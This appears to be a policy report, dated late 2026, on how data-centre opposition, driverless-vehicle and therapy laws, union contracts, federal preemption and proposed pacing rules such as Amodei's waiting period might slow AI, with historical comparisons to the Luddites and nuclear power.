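Most opponents have used hearings, petitions and lawsuits, but a few people have used violence. In April 2026 somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Nobody was hurt. Local police investigated with help from the FBI.

A few days later, a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a suspect the same day, and state and federal prosecutors brought serious charges. The attack seems to have been motivated more by fear of AI itself than by opposition to any data centre. Police have also arrested people at heated council meetings, including one in Port Washington in December 2025.

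Unlike the government that suppressed the Luddites, today's authorities have treated attacks as individual crimes and have not sent troops to protect construction sites. They have had little need to, because opponents can often stop a project legally. Threats could still make officials less willing to vote for a project or serve on a council, but there is no good evidence yet of how often this happens.

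### How much construction opponents have stopped

The best-known estimates come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. The table compares two of them with a later figure from The Week's *The data center backlash*.

| Source | Period | Value of projects | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | May 2024 to March 2025 | $64 billion | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed |
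| Data Center Watch | Late March to June 2025 | $98 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| The Week | January to March 2026 | About $130 billion | At least 75 projects blocked or cancelled |

People often quote these numbers carelessly. Landes's *Wisconsin City Passes First-Ever Anti-Data Center Referendum in the U.S* describes all $98 billion as blocked, although that figure includes delayed projects. In the earlier period, delays made up more than two-thirds of the total.

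Dollars are also hard to convert into computing capacity, because the figures developers announce sometimes include chips and sometimes don't. A gigawatt of AI data centre costs roughly $50 billion with chips but perhaps $11 billion without them, so the $130 billion could represent anything from 2.6 gigawatts to nearly 12.

S&P Global forecast in October 2025 that American data centres would draw about 14 gigawatts more from the grid in 2026 than in 2025. The low estimate of projects lost in one quarter equals about a fifth of that growth, and the high estimate equals most of it. But few of these projects would have opened in 2026, and some would never have found customers or finance. Developers also have reason to announce more projects than they expect to finish. The true loss is probably well below even the low estimate, especially since some projects will reappear elsewhere.

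Nobody has published an average delay per data centre project comparable to Kitschelt's figures for reactors. The known pauses range from six months in three places in Maine to two years in the Maryland county, much shorter than the average delay to American nuclear plants. But a company can build a large data centre in about two years, so a one-year pause could increase the building time by half.

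### Moving to another site

In October 2025 Microsoft dropped a plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area. It was already building in the neighbouring village of Mount Pleasant, which approved plans for 15 more data centre buildings in January 2026. The objections in Caledonia probably did not reduce the region's computing capacity.

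A city's refusal may not force a developer to move. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of a large data centre. Annexation would have given the project access to city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, and continued with the project, switching to an air-cooled design that would use less water.

Moves between states are harder to detect. According to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026), critics of the New York order predicted that it would drive investment out of the state. It is too soon to tell whether they were right. Most AI work does not require a data centre near its users, so a developer turned away from New York could build in Pennsylvania or Texas instead.

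The best evidence that bans can push data centres into other countries comes from Singapore. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity, and began accepting a limited number again in 2022. During and after the pause, developers built heavily in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. Land and power were also cheaper there, so Johor would have gained some of this business anyway. American companies are building data centres abroad too, but they have many reasons for this, including foreign subsidies and customers. Nobody has shown that local bans in the United States caused a significant share of those projects.

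### Power, turbines and chips

Data centres can also face long delays in places that welcome them. Northern Virginia has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, and in 2024 its main utility warned that new large ones might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Developers who try to avoid the queue by generating their own electricity have faced long waits for gas turbines. In November 2025 two new data centres in Santa Clara, California, had their permits but stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply enough power.

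These delays often overlap with local ones. Suppose a developer needs four years to get a grid connection and one year to get a state permit, and can pursue both at once. If the state pauses permits for a year, the permit takes two years instead of one, but the data centre still opens in the fourth year because it has to wait for power. If power were available after one year, the same pause would delay the opening by a year. New York's order therefore most delays developers who have already secured power but had not completed their permit applications by July.

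Power shortages and local opposition also reinforce each other. When demand from data centres raises electricity prices, more residents object to new centres. Opponents can then delay the power lines and generators needed to relieve the shortage.

If chips are the scarcest input, a local ban should have little effect on national AI capacity, because the chips intended for one county will go to a data centre in another. A ban matters more if sites with power are scarcest. Microsoft seems to have been in that situation in November 2025, when its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company could end up with chips it had nowhere to plug in. A county that rejected a data centre on a site with a ready power supply at that time probably slowed the growth of AI capacity, at least until the company found another site.

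## Limiting what AI may do: driverless vehicles, licensed work and union contracts

Local bans on data centres can limit the supply of computing power, while other laws and contracts restrict the use of AI itself. Some ban a particular use, others allow it on conditions such as keeping a human in charge, and a few require payments to the workers it affects. Driverless vehicles have the longest record of such rules and the best data.

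### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began opening its driverless taxis to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026. That brought the service to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

New York does not allow such a service. State law requires a driver to keep one hand on the wheel, and WGY's *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026) reports that companies can get an exemption only for testing. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial driverless taxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan in February 2026. Her spokesperson said "the support was not there", according to Insurance Journal's *New York Governor Hochul Pulls Robotaxi Expansion Proposal* (2026). The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents more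 than 20,000 drivers, had opposed the plan because its members could lose work, according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*. In New York City, Waymo had been testing eight cars with a specialist at the wheel. The city let this pilot expire on 31 March, according to Zipper's *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026).

Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. The table adds up Bloomberg's estimates, reprinted in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026), and leaves out the newest and smallest fleets.

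| State | Paid rides with nobody at the wheel | Waymo cars, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Allowed with state permits | More than 2,100 |
| Arizona | Allowed | More than 500 |
| Texas | Allowed | More than 450 |
| Florida | Allowed | More than 250 |
| Georgia | Allowed | More than 200 |
| Tennessee | Allowed | More than 100 |
| New York | Not allowed | None in commercial service |

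New York clearly has no driverless taxis because of its law, since Waymo wanted to enter the state. The law probably has a much smaller effect on the national total, because Waymo has a limited number of cars and can run them in Denver instead of Buffalo. As long as Waymo has other willing cities to expand into, New York's refusal mostly changes where driverless taxis operate.

Other proposals would let the cars operate but require a person on board. Boston councillors proposed an ordinance that would keep driverless taxis out until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs, and would then require a human operator in each one, according to Bloomberg News' *Boston Weighs Clampdown on Robotaxis in Threat to Waymo*. A Massachusetts bill, *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles*, would require an operator in any driverless vehicle that carries passengers or goods. For a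 taxi company, this requirement works much like a ban, because the company would pay for the sensors and computers and still pay a driver's wages. The red flag acts similarly made the owner of a light steam carriage pay someone to walk in front.

Unions have mostly won by preventing new laws. Where state law is unclear or forbids driverless operation, the companies need a bill to pass, so opponents only have to block it. Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills* lists six states where the Teamsters, a union with many lorry drivers, helped defeat such bills in 2026: Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia and Washington. Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026) counted at least eight states with stalled bills by May, including New York.

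Competing companies have lobbied too. Uber has pushed for laws that would require a mixed network of driverless cars and human drivers, which would suit Uber better than Waymo, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026). A New Jersey bill would in effect ban Tesla's taxis, which use only cameras, by requiring at least two other kinds of sensor.

The drivers' worry about work has some support. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports data from the analytics company Gridwise showing that Los Angeles drivers have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived. A general fall in demand or more drivers could also explain the decline.

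### Driverless lorries

California allowed driverless taxis years before driverless lorries. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more. In 2023 the legislature passed a bill requiring any future self-driving lorries to carry a person, by 105 votes to six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as he did a similar bill in 2024, described in the California Air Resources Board's *2024* summary. A third bill, for delivery vehicles, passed the Assembly by 57 votes to seven in 2025, but LegiScan's *CA AB33* shows that the Senate shelved it that September.

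Autonomous lorries stayed off California's roads after these vetoes because the DMV's own ban remained until 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the rules that replaced it. A manufacturer must test its heavy vehicles for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and then another 500,000 without one before it can apply to run them commercially. For cars the figure is 50,000 miles in each phase. A company with ten test lorries, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would need a year of driving to complete both phases, while one with fifty would need about ten weeks.

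*Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reported in August that Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to receive test permits. That month, Teamsters California (2026) sued to have the rules repealed. The union argues that the DMV avoided a required economic study by using a process meant for changes that cost or save less than $50 million in their first year, and that the DMV wrongly claimed no jobs would disappear.

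The union may do better with the next governor than in court. It says that Xavier Becerra promised during the campaign to reverse the lorry rules. Becerra won the November election and takes office in January 2027, but CalMatters' *Xavier Becerra is California's next governor* (2026) notes that he made few policy commitments. Reversal could also be slow, since the present rules took about 20 months, from August 2024 to April 2026, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle milestones*. If repeal took as long, some companies could finish their testing before the rules changed.

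Newsom did sign one driverless-vehicle bill in September 2026, SB 1246, though it does not require anyone on board. It sets standards for the staff who assist vehicles remotely and requires companies to train local emergency crews and report their response times, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026).

The same happened in Colorado in 2025, when Governor Jared Polis vetoed a bill requiring a driver in commercial self-driving vehicles, as Daily Fly's *With more self-driving cars on the road* reports. In both states, large majorities or well-organised unions persuaded legislators, but the governors sided with the companies.

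A federal rule also hinders driverless lorries by requiring someone to put warning signs on the road around a lorry that breaks down. Aurora still began hauling freight in Texas with nobody at the wheel in 2025, so Reason (2026) exaggerates when it calls the rule a "de facto ban" on driverless lorries. Within weeks of Aurora's launch, Paccar, which made the lorries, asked Aurora to put an observer back in the driver's seat, although Texas law did not require one.

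### Work reserved for licensed people

States have long decided who may practise as a doctor, lawyer or therapist, and some now use that power to limit AI. Illinois passed one of the strictest of these laws, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in August 2025. The state department that enforces the act said the law would protect patients and the jobs of qualified therapists.

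Section 10 of the Act divides a therapist's work into parts. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and messages about appointments. Supplementary support includes keeping notes, looking for trends in anonymised data and finding outside services for a client. Therapeutic communication is any exchange meant to diagnose or treat a client's mental or behavioural problems, including listening, giving advice and offering emotional support.

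Section 15 lets licensed professionals use AI for the first two kinds of work, provided they take full responsibility for the results. If the session is recorded or transcribed, the therapist must tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's consent. Ticking a box to accept general terms of use does not count as consent.

Section 20 of the Illinois law bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed person conducts it. A licensed therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

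Section 25 keeps therapy records confidential, and section 30 sets a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Section 35 exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material not presented as therapy.

The Act therefore bans AI from acting as a therapist but lets therapists use it as an assistant under certain conditions. It probably does little about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, because it is aimed at services that people provide or advertise as therapy, and ChatGPT's maker does not sell it as that. Nevada passed a similar ban in 2025, with fines of up to $15,000. Utah instead lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they disclose that the user is talking to a machine and obey limits on advertising and the sale of users' data.

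### Union contracts

Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The Writers Guild of America won a rule that AI output does not count as literary material. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft but must disclose that AI produced it, and the writer does not lose pay or credit as a result. This removes much of the studio's financial reason to start with an AI draft. Studios cannot require writers to use AI, and writers need the studio's consent to use it.

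The contract of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, charges producers more directly for using AI. A producer who makes a digital replica of an actor with the actor's participation needs consent for each use, based on a reasonably specific description of that use. The producer must also pay for the days the actor would have worked in person, so the replica saves money only on such things as travel and sets. The contract sets no such minimum for replicas made from existing footage, and the actor and the producer negotiate the fee. For synthetic performers, who resemble no real actor, the producer only had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain.

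Both contracts expired in 2026, and the unions agreed to new four-year contracts without striking. These keep the 2023 approach of consent, disclosure and payment. Before the talks, SAG-AFTRA's negotiators had discussed charging producers a fee for each synthetic performer, which became known as the "Tilly tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. The fee resembled the dockworkers' royalty on shipping containers. SAG-AFTRA's 2026 contract still allows synthetic performers.

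SAG-AFTRA's 2025 video game contract, which followed a strike of almost a year, lets performers suspend their consent to new material made with their digital replicas during a strike. Without this right, companies could use strikers' voices to keep working. Dockworkers went further in their 2025 contract, which bans some machines outright.

Journalists at Politico have shown that such clauses can be enforced. Their union contract required 60 days' notice of AI tools that would substantially change members' work, and human oversight of AI used in reporting. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by using two AI products, one of which published live summaries of political events. But a union contract, like the Nottingham hosiers' agreements of 1811, covers only the employers that sign it, so studios and news sites without a union can use the same tools without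 asking their workers.

### Who may legislate

Companies that operate nationally would rather deal with one federal law than fifty state laws, particularly if the federal law is weaker. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through legislation, executive order and lawsuits.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision in July, after Democrats objected, as did Republican governors and state officials. An attempt to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill failed that December.

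Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. In the same order, he told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the order depends on judges, on Congress or on states giving way.

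In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. The state had postponed the law once before Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. In May the legislature replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027, so the court did not have to decide whether the original was constitutional. Because local businesses had been lobbying against the law since before it passed, it is hard to say how much the federal government contributed to the change.

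California, by contrast, is moving toward stricter limits on AI. On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations that include independent oversight of AI companies and a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency. A supporter quoted in Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) noted that they also include a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Becerra promised to act quickly on legislation in January.

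Congress has made more progress on driverless vehicles than on AI in general. In February a House panel voted 12 to 11 to advance the SELF DRIVE Act, which would limit state and local power over driverless cars. Debbie Dingell, one of its two sponsors, withdrew her support and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Driverless lorries were less divisive. On 22 May the House transport committee voted 62 to two for a $580 billion highway bill that includes a federal framework for them, as Holland & Knight (2026) report. The margin was probably so wide partly because the bill also covers roads and bridges. The bill would replace roadside warning signs with lights on the cab, and Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* says it could override at least some state and local rules. It would still require a human on board when lorries carry hazardous loads or vehicles transport children,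 according to Overdrive's *Parking, predatory truck leasing, ELD certification*.

### Europe's delay and a lawsuit against the developers

The European Union's AI Act sets conditions for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants, grading students and deciding who gets a loan. Providers must manage risks, keep records, and design their systems so that a person can oversee and override them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for these uses, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

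An EU amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The technical standards for companies to follow were not ready, and businesses had lobbied for more time. Employers can use AI to sort job applications for another 16 months without meeting these duties, although data protection and discrimination law still apply.

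On 12 November 2026 the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to stop the development of the most advanced AI. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

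That law allows a judge to issue an injunction, but a private plaintiff must first show that it lost money or property because of the unfair practice. In 2023 California's highest court let a doctors' association meet this test by showing that it had diverted staff time to fight an insurer's policy, so nonprofits may be able to do the same. Persuading a judge to halt an industry will be much harder. In the Calvert Cliffs case of 1971, opponents of nuclear power could point to a specific duty that Congress had placed on a licensing agency. AI developers need no licence, so the judge would have to decide without such a statute what makes a model too dangerous to build. Even a complete victory would leave people free to use existing models.

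### Have any of these rules slowed the use of AI?

In October 2023, one of Cruise's driverless taxis in California hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her along the road. Three weeks later the state's DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying the company had withheld information, and its driverless service stopped. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on driverless taxis in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and soon carried far more passengers than Cruise ever had, so the suspension had more effect on which company grew than on how fast the technology spread.

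The latest figures suggest that permits are not the main limit on Waymo in the areas it already serves. State data compiled in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1.53 million rides in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier, but rides in the whole quarter fell by 3%. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Its cars had no passenger for 48% of their miles, which may mean that the fleet had outgrown demand. Permits matter more when Waymo expands to new areas. California approved service in San Diego in mid-August, and Waymo opened there about two weeks later. But it opened in Denver and Tampa at the same time, so it may not have been ready much sooner.

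The evidence on therapy is only anecdotal. The company behind Ash, a chatbot sold for mental health support, blocked users in Illinois after the 2025 law. Nobody seems to have measured whether people there now use AI less for emotional support or have switched to general chatbots.

There is also no good evidence that the Hollywood contracts have slowed the use of AI. Studios do not publish how many scripts began as AI drafts or how many replicas they have made, so current use cannot be compared with the years before 2023. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems have not started, so they cannot have had a direct effect, though some companies may have held back products in anticipation. The lawsuit against the developers was only three weeks old in early December 2026.

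The best measurement of a ban's effect comes from Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI in 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT was unavailable there for most of April. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, 2023) compared the daily output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools that hide a user's location. The study measured programming rather than use of ChatGPT, but it suggests that a national ban on an online service loses much of its effect within days.

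## Arguments over whether the historical cases apply to AI

The quick recovery of Italy's programmers fits a common reading of history, in which opponents of a new technology protest loudly and then lose. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* applies that reading to AI. One of its examples is Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe who appealed to the Doge of Venice against the printing press in the early 1470s and was ignored. De Strata complained that cheap books were teaching young girls to sin, but his monastery also earned money by copying manuscripts.

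According to an essay in Transformer, workers who oppose a new machine lose because there are so few of them. The machine ruins a small group and brings cheaper goods to nearly everyone else. British textiles employed up to a million people in the 1810s, but only a few thousand were active Luddites, and many of them were skilled men defending a protected trade. AI may likewise leave junior lawyers with less work, while most people pay lower legal fees. The essay adds that hardly any group of workers, union or guild has ever blocked a technology entirely in the long run.

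### Winners and losers

The number of Luddites is a poor guide to how many people lost income. Frame-breakers risked transportation or death, so most of those who lost income did something else, such as signing the Midland knitters' petition, or did nothing. The hand-loom weavers alone far outnumbered the Luddites. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) finds that weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

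There were also fewer winners at first than Transformer suggests. On the figures Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, average real wages in Britain hardly rose until the 1830s. Cheaper cloth helped, but clothing was a small part of what people bought. Even workers in the cotton factories gained little between about 1820 and 1850. Economic historians still argue about these numbers, and Gregory Clark's price index gives a higher estimate of real wage growth.

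The mechanization of cotton spinning had gone much better for workers. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early eighteenth century and 300 by about 1795. Yet attacks on cotton-spinning machines largely stopped after 1779, because cheap yarn created well-paid work at hand looms and many spinners took it up. When the power loom then replaced the hand loom, no other trade grew fast enough to provide similar work for the weavers.

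Acemoglu and Johnson explain the difference by what one more worker is worth to an employer. Suppose ten hand weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and an eleventh would add another ten. The employer then buys power looms, and two attendants make 200 yards a day. Output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 100, but a third attendant would add almost nothing, because two can tend all the looms. Wages rise only if the machines create new tasks or other industries start hiring. The economist David Ricardo told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he retracted this two years later in a new chapter of his main book.

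Whether AI resembles the spinning machine or the power loom is still unclear. Acemoglu and Johnson think either is possible, depending on whether companies use AI mainly to replace workers or to give them new tasks. If displaced workers find equally good jobs, opposition should fade as it did among the cotton spinners. If they don't, the large majority of contented winners that Transformer describes may take decades to appear.

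### Political power and early bargains

Transformer itself points out that the comparison is weaker because AI threatens lawyers, doctors, accountants and writers, who have far more influence over politics and the press than weavers did. Fewer than a tenth of British men could vote before 1832.

This influence probably matters most in licensed professions, where a state can reserve the work for people, as Illinois did with therapy. Programmers have no licensing board to turn to. Members of a profession can also disagree, since the partners of a law firm may profit from software that replaces their junior lawyers.

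Workers have more to bargain with before a machine can replace them than afterwards. The Luddites organised after their employers had started using cheaper methods, but the Pacific dockworkers gave up their work rules for money while most ships still needed large crews to unload them. Many office workers are now in a similar position to the dockworkers, because employers need them to check AI's output and to do what it can't, so they have a good reason to negotiate early. But an employer who doubts that AI will ever do the job has no reason to pay much, and workers without a union have nobody to negotiate for them.

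Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) focuses less on whether the Luddites won than on what they wanted, a say in how employers used the machines. It calls for rules on where employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers, and compares these to zoning and environmental reviews. It also urges journalists to stop repeating that AI is inevitable. In Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston likewise calls the inevitability argument misleading. Both articles mostly argue about what people should do, so they could be right even if Transformer's forecast is too. Neither gives much reason to expect that such rules would pass.

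### Technologies that people gave up

Transformer's claim that nobody permanently blocks a technology is about workers. Other opponents have had more success. Germany, for example, closed its nuclear reactors. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, lists cases in which somebody had a large incentive to use a technology but held back. AI Impacts has investigated three of them.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Main obstacle |
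|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition that grew into national movements |
| Vaccine challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers) | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | Ethics boards take the blame for harm but get no credit for speed |

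The estimates are rough, each covering a tenfold range. A bigger problem is that nobody in particular stood to collect most of the money. For example, a drug company could not have charged for all the lives an earlier vaccine would have saved. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show people resisting strong temptation, and expects companies to profit from AI more easily.

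AI Impacts also lists cases it has not investigated. One of them, chlorofluorocarbons, may be more relevant to AI because they were already in refrigerators and spray cans around the world when governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. But manufacturers could switch to other chemicals, while AI has no obvious substitute.

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas offers a longer list in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, partly because they later assume unbuilt machines would never have worked.

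Sometimes that assumption is correct. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries seem a more likely reason. Maas doesn't claim that restraint would be easy with AI. Restraint has been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI earns money at every stage, and several companies build it. Public dislike has grown since Maas wrote, at least of data centres.

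### The pace of AI and the pace of law

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the testing organisation METR, reports that the length of task AI can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

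The table shows how much the task length would grow during some legal processes described earlier, if each rate held steady.

| Process | Time taken | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the Frame-Breaking Act, 1812 | 5 weeks | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| EU postponement of its first high-risk AI duties | 16 months | 22 times | 5 times |
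| Writing California's driverless lorry rules | 20 months | 47 times | 7 times |

The trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The task lengths were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, that error would shift the date when AI reaches a given level by about four months, which hardly matters to a legislature that needs two years to act. But METR's tasks are largely about software, so a 47-fold increase doesn't mean that AI has become 47 times more useful to a haulage firm or a hospital.

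Governments can also act quickly when they already have the power. California suspended Cruise's driverless taxis three weeks after an accident, and New York's governor paused data centres by executive order. Both states already had that power because the companies needed permits. No American agency licenses general-purpose AI models, so officials who wanted to stop one would usually need a new law first.

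That law might go out of date if it listed particular abilities or products. A rule covering every new model above a certain size, or every model stronger than the last, would stay current longer.

### Borders and the rivalry with China

A person in a country that bans an AI service can often reach it through a server abroad, or download a different model and run it at home. The data centres behind the strongest models are much harder to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Governments can also control exports of the chips they use. Laws are therefore likely to have more effect on the supply of computing power than on how individuals use AI.

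However, inspectors can find a data centre without learning what its computers are doing. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a new AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. An inspector can recognise a reactor under construction, but would need access to records or software to enforce a limit on AI training.

Rivalry with France was one reason British ministers protected textile machines, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar argument about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But he thinks democracies can still slow down. He proposes that the United States keep its chip export controls while seeking a safety agreement with China.

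The comparison with France fails in one important respect, because a better loom did not endanger the country that built it, whereas many AI developers fear losing control of their own systems. If Chinese leaders share that fear, both governments have a reason to agree on limits. They have at least arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents. If only one side is worried, the rivalry will work against restrictions, much as rivalry with France did in 1812.

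### Building models and using them

People who talk about "slowing AI" often don't say whether they mean the building of stronger models or the use of existing ones. The two move at very different speeds. METR's doubling time implies that the length of tasks models can complete grows tenfold in a year, while use at work is rising gradually. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Census Bureau figures reported by Fortune in December show that a quarter of American businesses use AI.

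These figures put the technology past the halfway point of its spread among American employees if measured by occasional use, but still near the start if measured by daily use. Even if every company stopped training new models, daily use could keep growing for years as employers learned what the existing ones could do.

A law can affect the use of AI without much affecting its development, or the reverse. The Illinois therapy law limits one use of AI but gives developers no reason to stop training models. A limit on training would leave today's models available to therapists and everyone else. Restrictions on data centres affect both use and development, because companies use the same kinds of chips to train models and to run them for customers, and a company short of chips would have to choose between the two.

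Limits on use can slow development indirectly, as AI Impacts argues happened with nuclear power. Each doubling of capacity had cut the cost of a reactor by a steady percentage, until rules and protests from about 1970 reduced construction and so the chance to learn from it. AI Impacts is unsure how far this applies to AI, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems without selling them widely. But developers need money, so a restriction that took away a large share of their customers would probably slow their research too.

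AI companies use their own models to develop the next ones, so building AI is hard to separate from using it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but more code does not necessarily mean faster progress. METR looked for better evidence inside the company. It estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the difference (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration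 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Developers who ask for limits

The mill owners of 1812 wanted the government to protect their machines, whereas some AI developers now want it to slow AI development. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI to improve more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. The government could also block training or releases, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

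Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). During the wait, the company cannot use the new model to research stronger ones. The rule slows development but still lets the company sell the model.

The effect depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the next model would take 180 days to develop with the old model's help. The table shows how long it would take with the new model's help, if researchers carried on at the old speed during the wait.

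| Waiting period | New model doubles the speed of research | New model makes research ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

If the new model only doubles the speed, a 14-day wait adds 8% to the development time. If AI comes to do most of the research, the same wait adds about 70%, and a 90-day wait makes the work take more than five times as long. The rule would therefore slow development only a little at first, but much more in the situation Amodei fears, where each model quickly builds a better one.

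David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. He argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His point about costs is reasonable, since a $10 million audit is trivial for a company with sales of $10 billion but ruinous for one with sales of $10 million. Whether he is right about small models depends on which models the law covers. Amodei's proposal is for "frontier" companies, which build the most advanced models, and a high enough threshold would spare most small firms. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, and Sacks's objection would apply to a law that covered those too.

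Amodei's position on other laws makes the charge of regulatory capture less convincing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm. A company mainly seeking protection would probably want one federal law that overrode the states and limited lawsuits.

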